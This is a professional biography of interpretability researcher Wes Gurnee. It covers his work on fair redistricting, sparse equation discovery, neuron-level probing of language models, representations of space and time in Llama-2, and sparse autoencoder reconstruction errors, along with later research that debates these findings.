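# Wes Gurnee: A Professional Biography

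## From election maps to language models: education and the route into interpretability

Wes Gurnee is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He works in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts and their interactions. He became known as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for studying what single neurons in language models respond to and for finding evidence, with the physicist Max Tegmark, that such models represent places and dates internally. He attended the research program MATS in the winter of 2022-23. According to its profile of him, *Wes Gurnee*, his work at Anthropic is on extracting circuits (the chains of internal steps behind a model's output) from the most capable models.

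Gurnee trained in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that searches for the best decision among a vast number of permitted ones. His first papers were about congressional districts and differential equations. Like his later work, they depend on choosing a few items from a large pool so that the items work well together. The items were electoral districts at first, then the terms of an equation, and finally neurons.

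### Cornell and the redistricting papers

Gurnee graduated from Cornell University in 2020. There he worked with David Shmoys, a professor of operations research, on gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favor one party. State legislatures draw most U.S. House districts, so the party in power can often shape the map to its advantage. Nearly all earlier computational remedies ignored political data and optimized for compact districts, on the theory that maps drawn this way would be fair. In *Fairmandering*, Gurnee and Shmoys (2021) rejected that theory and built a method that optimizes for fairness directly.

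They started with a textbook formulation, which lists every legal district in a state and has a solver pick a set that covers each census tract exactly once. This works only for fewer than about 100 tracts, and even Nebraska has 532. Generating districts one at a time does not help much, because an arbitrary district rarely combines with others to cover the state without gaps or overlaps.

The first step of Fairmandering therefore produces districts that fit together by construction. In a state with 16 seats, for example, the computer could cut the state into halves, then quarters, then eighths, each with room for two districts. If it then split each eighth into two districts in 32 different ways, it would have 8 × 32 × 2 = 512 districts after solving only 263 cutting problems. Any split of one eighth combines with any split of the others, so the 512 districts yield 32⁸ complete maps, over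 a trillion. These maps would resemble one another because they share the same upper cuts. In practice, Gurnee and Shmoys sampled hundreds or thousands of different first cuts and only a few cuts at each lower level. At every cut, a small optimization kept the pieces connected, compact and equal in population per seat.

The second step selects. Give each generated district *j* a variable *x<sub>j</sub>* that equals 1 if the final map includes it and 0 if not. The solver then looks for

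$$\min_x \Big|\sum_j c_j x_j\Big| \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j x_j = k,$$

where *k* is the number of seats and the chosen districts must cover every tract once. The number *c<sub>j</sub>* is the gap between the share of seats a party ought to have and its estimated chance of winning district *j*, which the two took from past statewide elections. What a party "ought" to have is left open, and this is the attraction of the design: a user can change the definition of fairness without generating new districts. Gurnee and Shmoys mostly used the efficiency gap, which compares how many votes each party wastes on losing candidates or on surplus majorities. With equal turnout, closing that gap means that a party with 55% of the vote should hold 60% of the seats.

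They ran the method on every state with more than one district. Across the 38 states with at least three seats, the size of the efficiency gap had an average correlation close to zero with all three measures of compactness. In Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Georgia, the more compact maps tended to be less fair because they packed the big cities into landslide Democratic districts. Using only reasonably shaped districts, a single mapmaker in charge of the whole country could set the expected Democratic share of the House anywhere from 43% to 62%. Gurnee told Lefkowitz (2020), in *'Fairmandering' draws fair districts using data science*, that maps made without partisan data are "not free from partisan bias."

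The range of outcomes is more reliable than any claim about how common a given outcome is, because maps that share cuts are not independent samples. The forecasts are also crude. Gurnee and Shmoys conceded that their model was the wrong one to use when someone knows more about a district, such as who the incumbent is, but argued that a simple model would be easier to accept politically.

The work won the 2020 undergraduate prize of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, and Gurnee founded an organization, also called Fairmandering, to promote its principles. The work also showed that only 15 states could draw a map on which the expected share of seats matched the share of votes. Where one party's supporters are spread thinly, as Republicans are in Massachusetts, there may be no way to draw single-seat districts that gives them a proportional share of seats.

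In a follow-up paper, *Combatting Gerrymandering with Ranked Choice Voting* (2021), Garg, Gurnee and colleagues changed the voting rule as well as the map, studying districts that elect several members each. Under the Single Transferable Vote, voters rank the candidates, any candidate who reaches a quota wins, and surplus votes pass to the voters' next choices. With three seats and 100,000 votes, the quota is 25,001. A party with 40,000 loyal voters has enough votes to win one of the three seats, whereas a winner-take-all rule would give it none.

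The team extended the Fairmandering algorithm to search for good and bad maps under this rule. Simulating a ranked election in every candidate district would have taken far too long for a search over about a trillion maps per state, so they assumed that voters rank all of their own party's candidates above the other party's. Under that assumption, the parties' vote shares alone determine how many seats each party wins, up to rounding. In three-member districts under this rule, an independent commission could reach a proportional result in every state, again up to rounding, and a partisan mapmaker lost much of the power to gerrymander. Simulations in which some voters crossed party lines gave similar results. Larger districts with winner-take-all voting did worse than the current system.

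Federal law has banned multi-member House districts since 1967, so the study bears on a reform Congress has yet to pass, the Fair Representation Act. Gurnee told Fleischman (2021), in *Ranked choice, multimember districts blunts gerrymandering*, that the aim was to "put a tool in the hands of policymakers." The final version, *Combating Gerrymandering with Ranked Choice Voting* (2026), appeared in *Operations Research* in June 2026, nearly five years after the first draft and long after Gurnee had left the subject.

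### Google, MIT and the search for short equations

By November 2020 Gurnee was a software engineer at Google, and by late September 2021 he was a doctoral student at MIT's Operations Research Center. His exact start date at MIT is not on record. His adviser was Dimitris Bertsimas, an optimization researcher who has advised an unusually large number of doctoral students. Bertsimas congratulated his 106th on his *Students* page in August 2025.

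Bertsimas had spent years on a question that statisticians long treated as hopeless, namely how to find the best small set of explanatory variables with a proof that no other set of that size does better. Bertsimas and Gurnee (2022), in *Learning Sparse Nonlinear Dynamics via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, applied the answer to physics. Suppose someone has measured a system over time (a fluid, a plasma, two animal populations) and wants the equations that govern it. An existing framework called SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, starts from a long list of terms that might appear in the equations and looks for a few that reproduce the data. For each variable *j* of the system, Bertsimas and Gurnee solved

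$$\min_{\xi}\ \|\dot X_j-\Theta(X)\,\xi\|_2^2+\lambda\|\xi\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\xi\|_0\le k.$$

Here $\dot X_j$ holds the measured rates of change, $\Theta(X)$ is a table with one column for each candidate term, and $\xi$ lists the coefficients. The first part is ordinary least squares, and the second is a mild penalty on large coefficients. The final condition, which matters most, allows at most *k* nonzero coefficients.

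One of their test cases was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables. The true equation for the second variable is

$$\dot y = 28x - xz - y,$$

which has three terms. Bertsimas and Gurnee offered the solver all products of the three variables up to the fifth degree, 56 candidates in all. There are 27,720 ways to choose three of them, which a computer could still check one by one. With six variables the same kind of list has 462 entries, and the number of ways to choose five is about 170 billion.

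Most researchers avoided the search with shortcuts. The usual one in this field fits all candidates at once, deletes those with small coefficients, and repeats. It fails when a true coefficient is small, as in the Hopf system, another of the test cases, where one coefficient is −0.05 and others have size 1. Another shortcut scores each candidate separately and keeps the top *k*, but the best individual candidates may not form the best combination. For example, if the target is (1, 1, 0) and the candidates are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (1, 1, 1), then C fits best alone, with a squared error of 0.67 against 1 for A or B. But any pair that includes C leaves an error of at least 0.5, while A and B together reproduce the target exactly.

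Mixed-integer optimization handles this by giving each candidate term an on/off switch and allowing at most *k* switches to be on. The solver divides the combinations into branches, calculates the lowest error each branch could contain, and discards a branch if that error is no lower than that of a solution it has already found. When no branches remain, the solver has proved that its best solution is optimal. This usually took seconds for the problems in the paper. More data could make it faster, because the size of the final problem depends only on the number of candidate terms.

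The exact method recovered the true equations from less data than four common shortcuts needed. Its advantage was modest on the Lorenz system and large on the Hopf system and a six-variable plasma model. The advantage disappeared at very high noise, where all the methods did about equally badly, and when the list of candidates was short and the coefficients were similar in size, where the shortcuts also found the right equation. The case for exact selection is therefore strongest when the pool of candidates is large and its members overlap, which fairly describes the inside of a neural network. The paper later appeared in *Nonlinear Dynamics*, and work on data-driven models of physical systems still cites it, most recently *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* (2026).

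### MATS and the change of field

In the winter of 2022-23 Gurnee joined the third cohort of MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors. That season MATS had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and ran for six weeks online and two months in person in Berkeley. Gurnee's mentor was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had worked at Anthropic and would soon be at Google DeepMind. Nanda estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*.

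Gurnee's research changed subject abruptly. *Wes Gurnee*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists the equations paper as his only new research paper of 2022, and every paper it lists from 2023 and 2024 is about language models. Gurnee has given no public account of why he switched. The closest he comes is describing himself, in a line that upcarta's *Wes Gurnee* reproduces, as a "PhD student interested in Mechanistic Interpretability, Optimization, and Governance." He did not say whether governance meant AI policy, the electoral reform he had already worked on, or both. In his thesis, Gurnee (2025) hoped to lay the groundwork for "monitoring, controlling, and aligning future powerful AI systems," but he wrote this at the end of his doctorate, and it may or may not be what first drew him to the subject.

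His project under Nanda was to find methods for "extracting concepts out of superposition," in the words of MATS. The phrase takes some unpacking.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer of the model reads from and adds to. Some layers move information between positions. The others process each position separately, and these contain the neurons that Gurnee went on to study. Leaving out some scaling and constant terms, such a layer computes

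$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h),$$

where *h* is the residual stream, the two *W*s are tables of weights that the model learned in training, and σ is a function that mostly flattens negative numbers to near zero. A neuron is one entry of σ(*W*<sub>in</sub>*h*), a single unit whose output for a given input is one number. That number is its activation. The word also covers the whole list of numbers that a part of the network produces.

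A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French." Nobody has a rigorous definition, and Nanda calls the idea fuzzy in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. To find out whether a model represents a feature, researchers often use a probe, a simple model trained to predict the property from the network's activations. If a probe can tell French from other languages using one layer's activations, the information is available in that layer, though the network might not use it.

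A model would be easiest to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. But a model may need to represent more features than it has neurons, and superposition is the hypothesis that it then stores them in overlapping directions. For instance, two neurons can represent three features if each feature gets its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. The features then interfere with each other. When one is fully on, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of zero. This interference may be tolerable if the features rarely occur together. Superposition also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because each responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and those that respond to one concept monosemantic.

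One later tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few features at a time from a large learned set. Researchers hope each feature will represent one concept, even where individual neurons do not.

Gurnee's first approach came from his own discipline. If a feature is spread over a few neurons, researchers have to find which ones, and a layer of 2,000 neurons contains more than 1.3 billion possible groups of three. Earlier probing studies had mostly scored neurons one at a time and kept the best, the shortcut that picks C in the toy case above. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2023) replaced the candidate terms with neurons and used exact selection for small *k*.

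## What single neurons represent: the studies with Bertsimas and Nanda

### Sparse probing

A *k*-sparse probe uses at most *k* neurons. To train one for the feature "this text is French," Gurnee and colleagues ran passages labeled by language through a model and recorded the activation of every neuron in one layer. A quick filter kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between French and other text. The solver then picked the best *k* of these, and the team fitted an ordinary linear classifier to those neurons alone. For groups too large for exact selection, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept the ones with the largest weights, and retrained, repeating this to work down from 256 neurons to one.

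They scored each probe on passages held back from training. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Varying *k* shows how widely a layer spreads a feature. If one neuron scores nearly as well as 256, that neuron carries most of the information. If one neuron scores badly but five together score well, the information is in a small group. The team ran the procedure on each layer of seven language models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features in ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, such as occupation.

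After a probe with *k* = 1 found the French neuron, the team still had to check what it represented and whether the model used it. The probe relied on activations averaged over whole passages, which cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. The team therefore recorded the neuron's activation on every token and found that it was active on French text in general and on little else. They then ablated it, fixing its activation at zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing this one neuron raised the loss (the prediction error) on French by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. These increases showed that the models were using the neurons. Such neurons plausibly help settle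 what an ambiguous token means. For example, one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" only in code written in the language Go.

The results for compound words were very different. A model reads "social security" as two tokens, and the pair means something that neither word means alone. For 21 such pairs, the team used probes to find many single neurons that separated the pair almost perfectly from the same words in other combinations. But the neurons' activations on a much wider range of text showed that they were not dedicated to those pairs. A neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responded to "prime factors," but also to "International Coven" and many other unrelated fragments. When the team ran 10 billion tokens through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe," so anyone who looked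 only at those 20 would have mistaken it for a German neuron.

A model can still recover the right phrase by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each respond with strength 1 to "social security" and to a hundred other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. "Social security" then produces a total of 3, and every other phrase at most 1. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons that behave roughly like this. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations observed, and the team believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. This works well for word pairs because two different pairs cannot end on the same token, so the model never has to detect both at once. A property like "this text is French" can be true at the same time as many others,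 which may be why it has its own neuron.

The two cases appear at different depths. In theory, a neuron that takes part in superposition should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, a constant that keeps it off unless its input is strong. The first quarter of the layers showed this pattern far more than the rest, while neurons for languages and other contexts were mostly in the middle layers. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but individual features varied. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, parts of speech hardly changed, and others split into finer features. For example, a neuron for capital letters might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations and for shouting.

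Much of the paper is about the limits of probing. If a probe can detect a feature with three neurons but not with one, the cause may be superposition, but it may also be composition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons that each represent a single feature: living, female and soccer. A probe's score also depends on its negative examples. One neuron scored above 0.95 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which random negative examples rarely include. The team also did not claim to have proven the French neuron monosemantic, since a proof would require a definition of French and a search through billions of tokens for rare exceptions. The neuron is already known to fire on French names in other languages.

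Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) reinforced these warnings in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, pointing out that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Gurnee and colleagues had guarded against one version of this problem by comparing single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons predicted the compound words better, so they had some special status in the network, regardless of what they represented.

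Gurnee led the project and did most of the research, while Nanda supervised the methods and looked for flaws in the results. The two also worked on a follow-up by Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023). It found that a neuron for detecting German text activates later neurons that complete common German phrases, and that this circuit forms gradually during training.

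### Universal neurons

Sparse probing can find only the features for which someone has prepared labels. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for interpretable neurons without using labels. They reasoned that if several networks learn the same neuron independently, it probably represents something real about language. They studied five models that used GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, and differed only in their random starting values. This was the easiest test available, because the models shared a design and training data.

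The team ran 100 million tokens through each copy and computed the correlation between every neuron in the first copy and every neuron in the other four. In the medium-sized model, with 98,304 neurons, that makes nearly 10 billion pairs per comparison. With so many candidates, some pairs will match fairly well by luck. The team therefore computed a baseline from random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and defined the excess correlation of neuron *i* as

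$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big).$$

Here ρ is the correlation with neuron *j* of copy *m*, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and its baseline is 0.2, its excess is 0.6.

The team called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. In the medium model, 1,253 neurons met this threshold, a little over 1%. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. One explanation is that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but testing this would require training larger models several times.

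Universal neurons are off most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a detector for a specific thing. Most of them fell into a few families:

| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
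| Position | How far into the text the token comes |
| Syntax | Grammar, such as negation, plurals or verb forms |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Japan |

Unigram neurons were the most common, and 18 of the 26 English letters had a universal alphabet neuron. Many neurons had near duplicates in the same model, which is odd if capacity is scarce. The team guessed that the duplicates either average out one another's errors or respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

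The second half of the study moved from what activates neurons to what they do. Each neuron writes to the residual stream through a fixed set of output weights. Multiplying these weights by the table that converts the stream into word scores shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely. Some neurons promote a coherent set of words, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others suppress one. Promoting neurons become more common past the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons predominate near the end. Oddly, suppressing neurons fire more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the two kinds together make the model's prediction better calibrated.

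One neuron in the last layer had very large output weights and almost no direct effect on any word's score. The team proposed that it acts through a step just before the scores, where the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the neuron adds a large amount that favors no word, the rescaling shrinks everything else. If two words have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 73% and 27% but keeps the order. When the team forced the neuron's activation to high values, the model's predictions became more uncertain in this way, so they named it an entropy neuron. In some cases, though, raising its activation made the model more certain, and they thought the full mechanism might be more complicated. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), a MATS project, followed up on these entropy neurons.

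A separate team later repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), they found that universal neurons appear early, that over 80% remain universal from one checkpoint to the next, and that ablating them significantly raises the loss.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Gurnee and colleagues concluded from the low share of universal neurons that individual neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours." Many researchers had already reached the same view for other reasons, and the field was turning to sparse autoencoders. But the low share is only weak evidence for this conclusion, because a neuron without a counterpart in another model may still have a clear function in its own.

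In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged the conclusion. They asked how few neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are." To test a group of neurons, they held all the others at their average activations and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, so circuits made of neurons could be as small as those made of SAE features. SAEs had done better in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured each layer's output, after the output weights had already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the activations before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap. Using neurons also avoids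 the reconstruction errors of SAEs, which Gurnee had examined in 2024.

The neurons in a small circuit for one task may also have other jobs. Two pieces from the interpretability company Goodfire addressed this possibility. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. Cammarata had helped find the best-known early example of superposition, in an image model, and now argued that the field had misread it. Cammarata proposed that neurons that look polysemantic have mostly grown from one concept into neighboring ones. For example, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself," which does not contain "iy." Cammarata presented this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on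 how broadly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one ignores.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied the technical evidence from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, and written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage rather than on random text. The team accepted that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

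The sparsity result looks less clear-cut across other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, a full account of what a model does on one token may get longer as models grow. The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked whether Goodfire's results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and other unusual inputs, where explanations would be most useful.

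The challenge closest to Gurnee's own work came from Anthropic's fellowship program. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the 2023 probing paper among the reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This sounds like a refutation of the 2023 result, but the two studies measured different things. On an input *x*, neuron *j* adds

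$$a_j(x)\,w_j$$

to the residual stream. The activation *a<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) changes with the input, whereas the output vector *w<sub>j</sub>* stays fixed once training is over. Gurnee and colleagues asked which inputs make *a<sub>j</sub>* large, and found long lists of unrelated phrases. Shone and Dunlap asked what the neuron then adds, reading the output vector with the J-lens, a method that lists the words an activation disposes a model to say.

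A neuron that looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs can still have a consistent output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that contributes "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

The new result counts against one inference in the 2023 paper. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that when the "prime factors" neuron fires, the rest of the model also gets a signal that "International Coven" is present. This should be uncommon if neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. But their example came from an early layer of a very small model, and a method that reads outputs as words may work better for neurons near the end of a network than for those near the start that help assemble word pairs.

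Researchers at Anthropic do not all share the new view. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still started from the assumption that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. In practical tests for *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods could. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

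## Maps, dates and faulty reconstructions: the work with Tegmark and the end of the doctorate

The neuron studies dealt mostly with features that are either present or absent, such as French text. At MIT, Gurnee worked with Max Tegmark on latitude and time, which vary continuously. Like the sparse probing work, their results raised the problem that a probe can find information in a network that the network does not use.

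### A map inside Llama-2

Skeptics have argued that a model trained only on text picks up an enormous number of correlations without any coherent picture of the world behind the text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested this by trying to extract a literal map from Meta's Llama-2 models. They put together six sets of names with known locations or dates:

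| Dataset | Names | Contents | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Cities, lakes, buildings and other places | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 29,997 | Counties, colleges, zip codes, landmarks | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 19,838 | Schools, churches, bridges, public housing | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | People who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
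| Entertainment | 31,321 | Songs, films and books, 1950 to 2020 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines, 2010 to 2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

They ran each name through the model and recorded the residual stream at its last token, layer by layer. With one row per name in the table of activations *A*, and the true coordinates or dates in *Y*, they fitted the probe

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \|Y-AW\|_2^2+\lambda\|W\|_2^2.$$

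This is the formula from Gurnee's differential equations paper without the limit on nonzero coefficients, so the probe can use every number in the activation. The R² columns show how much of the variation the probe explains among names held out of training. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Larger models did better, and a more flexible, nonlinear probe barely improved on the linear one. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected.

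### Coordinates or country labels?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves. Suppose a model has no representation of latitude, only a separate feature for each country. A probe could learn to output a latitude of 46 when the "France" feature is on and 36 when the "Japan" feature is on. The resulting map would look convincing, but its geography would come entirely from the coordinates used to train the probe.

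In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated how well a predictor would score if it knew only a place's country and always answered with that country's average coordinates. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while the probe on the 7B model reaches 0.88. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model represents a place's location more precisely than its country.

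Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe themselves by leaving out one country at a time during training and then using the probe to place that country's cities. They scored each prediction by the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from the training data. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own geometry and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into latitude and longitude, but they conceded that a hierarchy of labels, with regions above countries, could produce the same result.

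Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents. Every representation, Llama-2's included, then did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. The two results are compatible because a missing continent, unlike most missing countries, has few neighbors in the training data.

Barenholtz also asked how much of the map is available without a language model. Older word vectors give each word a fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Averaged vectors of the words in a name predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places that share a name, reached about 0.8 on both, equaling Llama-2 7B on dates. Llama-2 was still much more precise on places, with half of its predictions within 758 km of the true location, compared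 with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

One of Barenholtz's results supports Gurnee and Tegmark. After removing everything in Llama-2's activations that could be predicted from a place's country, Barenholtz trained a new probe on what was left. It still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the activations contain more than country labels. The case for a timeline of historical figures is weaker, because no representation ordered people meaningfully within a century. But Barenholtz did not test the entertainment and headline datasets, which span only 70 and 10 years. Sorting by century cannot explain the scores on those datasets, though yearly changes in vocabulary might help explain the headline scores.

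Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such maps could come from. They observed that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They proved that a word-vector model trained on statistics of this kind will arrange months in a circle and years along a curve, and that a linear probe can read coordinates from it. The structure survived when they removed every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other words also vary with the season. On this account, the statistics of text are enough to produce a coherent geometry, so the two hypotheses that Gurnee and Tegmark had presented as rivals, "superficial statistics" and coherent representations, are compatible.

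### Does the model use the map?

These results don't settle whether Llama-2 uses its map when it predicts text. To find out, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons tracked location or date fairly well by themselves, across cities, landmarks and other kinds of names, though nobody had trained them to do so. One "time neuron" in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed its activation at different values while the model completed sentences of the form "this book by this author was written in 19...," the predicted decade changed for all three titles they tried.

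They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, and listed the ten passages where switching off each neuron hurt prediction most. For one space neuron, most of these passages described tropical climates. For the other, the word the model had to predict was often "Europe." The model evidently uses these neurons, but climate zones and continents are categories, so the examples fit the label hypothesis about as well as the map hypothesis. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" that the representations support a fuller model of the world.

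Later studies intervened more directly. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activation for a city toward or away from the point that matched its true coordinates. Pushing it away made the model much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it closer helped little, which the team attributed to the model already being near its best. This shows that the direction matters, but a model could name the country using country labels rather than a map. Asking about distances or compass directions would be a better test of a map.

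*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a single direction in the residual stream that affects whether a model predicts the past or future tense after a year is mentioned. Replacing the value along this direction with the value for another year changes the tense. But a value taken from a four-digit number that is not a date also works, so the model may be using the size of the number rather than a representation of historical time.

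### The test of sparse autoencoders

By early 2024 many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would replace neurons as the basic unit of interpretability. For an activation *x*, training an SAE minimizes

$$\|x-\mathrm{SAE}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1,$$

where *f*(*x*) lists how active each feature is. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Neither measures what researchers want, which is a list of the features the model really computes with. In a forum post in March 2024, Gurnee, in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, examined how good a substitute these two goals are.

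The test compares two ways of damaging the same activation. Suppose the reconstruction lies at a distance ε from the original. Gurnee first replaced the original with the reconstruction and let the model finish its computation. He then replaced it with a random point, also at distance ε. If only the size of an error mattered, the two replacements would change the model's predictions equally. He measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

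$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where *P* holds the original probabilities of the next token and *Q* the new ones. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was evenly split between two words and the replacement makes it 75% to 25%, the divergence is about 0.14.

Gurnee ran 2 million tokens through GPT-2 small, using SAEs that researcher Joseph Bloom had released. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of the attention layers, which move information between positions, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. SAEs were already known to make activations too short, but this did not explain the gap, because shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. Errors adding up across a passage did not explain it either, because the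 gap stayed above a factor of two when he replaced the activation of a single token. Many reconstructions were no worse than random errors, while others were far worse.

He did not claim to know why, but he suggested that the penalty on active features might make an SAE drop features that often occur together. His example, from the work on places, was that an activation for Central Park might need features for the park, the city, the state and the country at once. Other possible causes were features that no single direction can represent, too little training, or some peculiarity of GPT-2.

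He first suggested, however, that the random baseline might be unfair. If activations have 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores 500 of them, a random error spreads evenly over all 1,000, so on average half of its squared length falls in the ignored dimensions. For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so this alone would make random errors look half as damaging as errors confined to the dimensions the model uses.

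Several readers thought this was the likely answer. One argued that the result might count in favor of SAEs, because if an SAE has learned the model's true features, its mistakes fall along directions the model uses, whereas a random vector is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Gurnee replied that nearly every reconstruction should then be much worse than random, and many were not.

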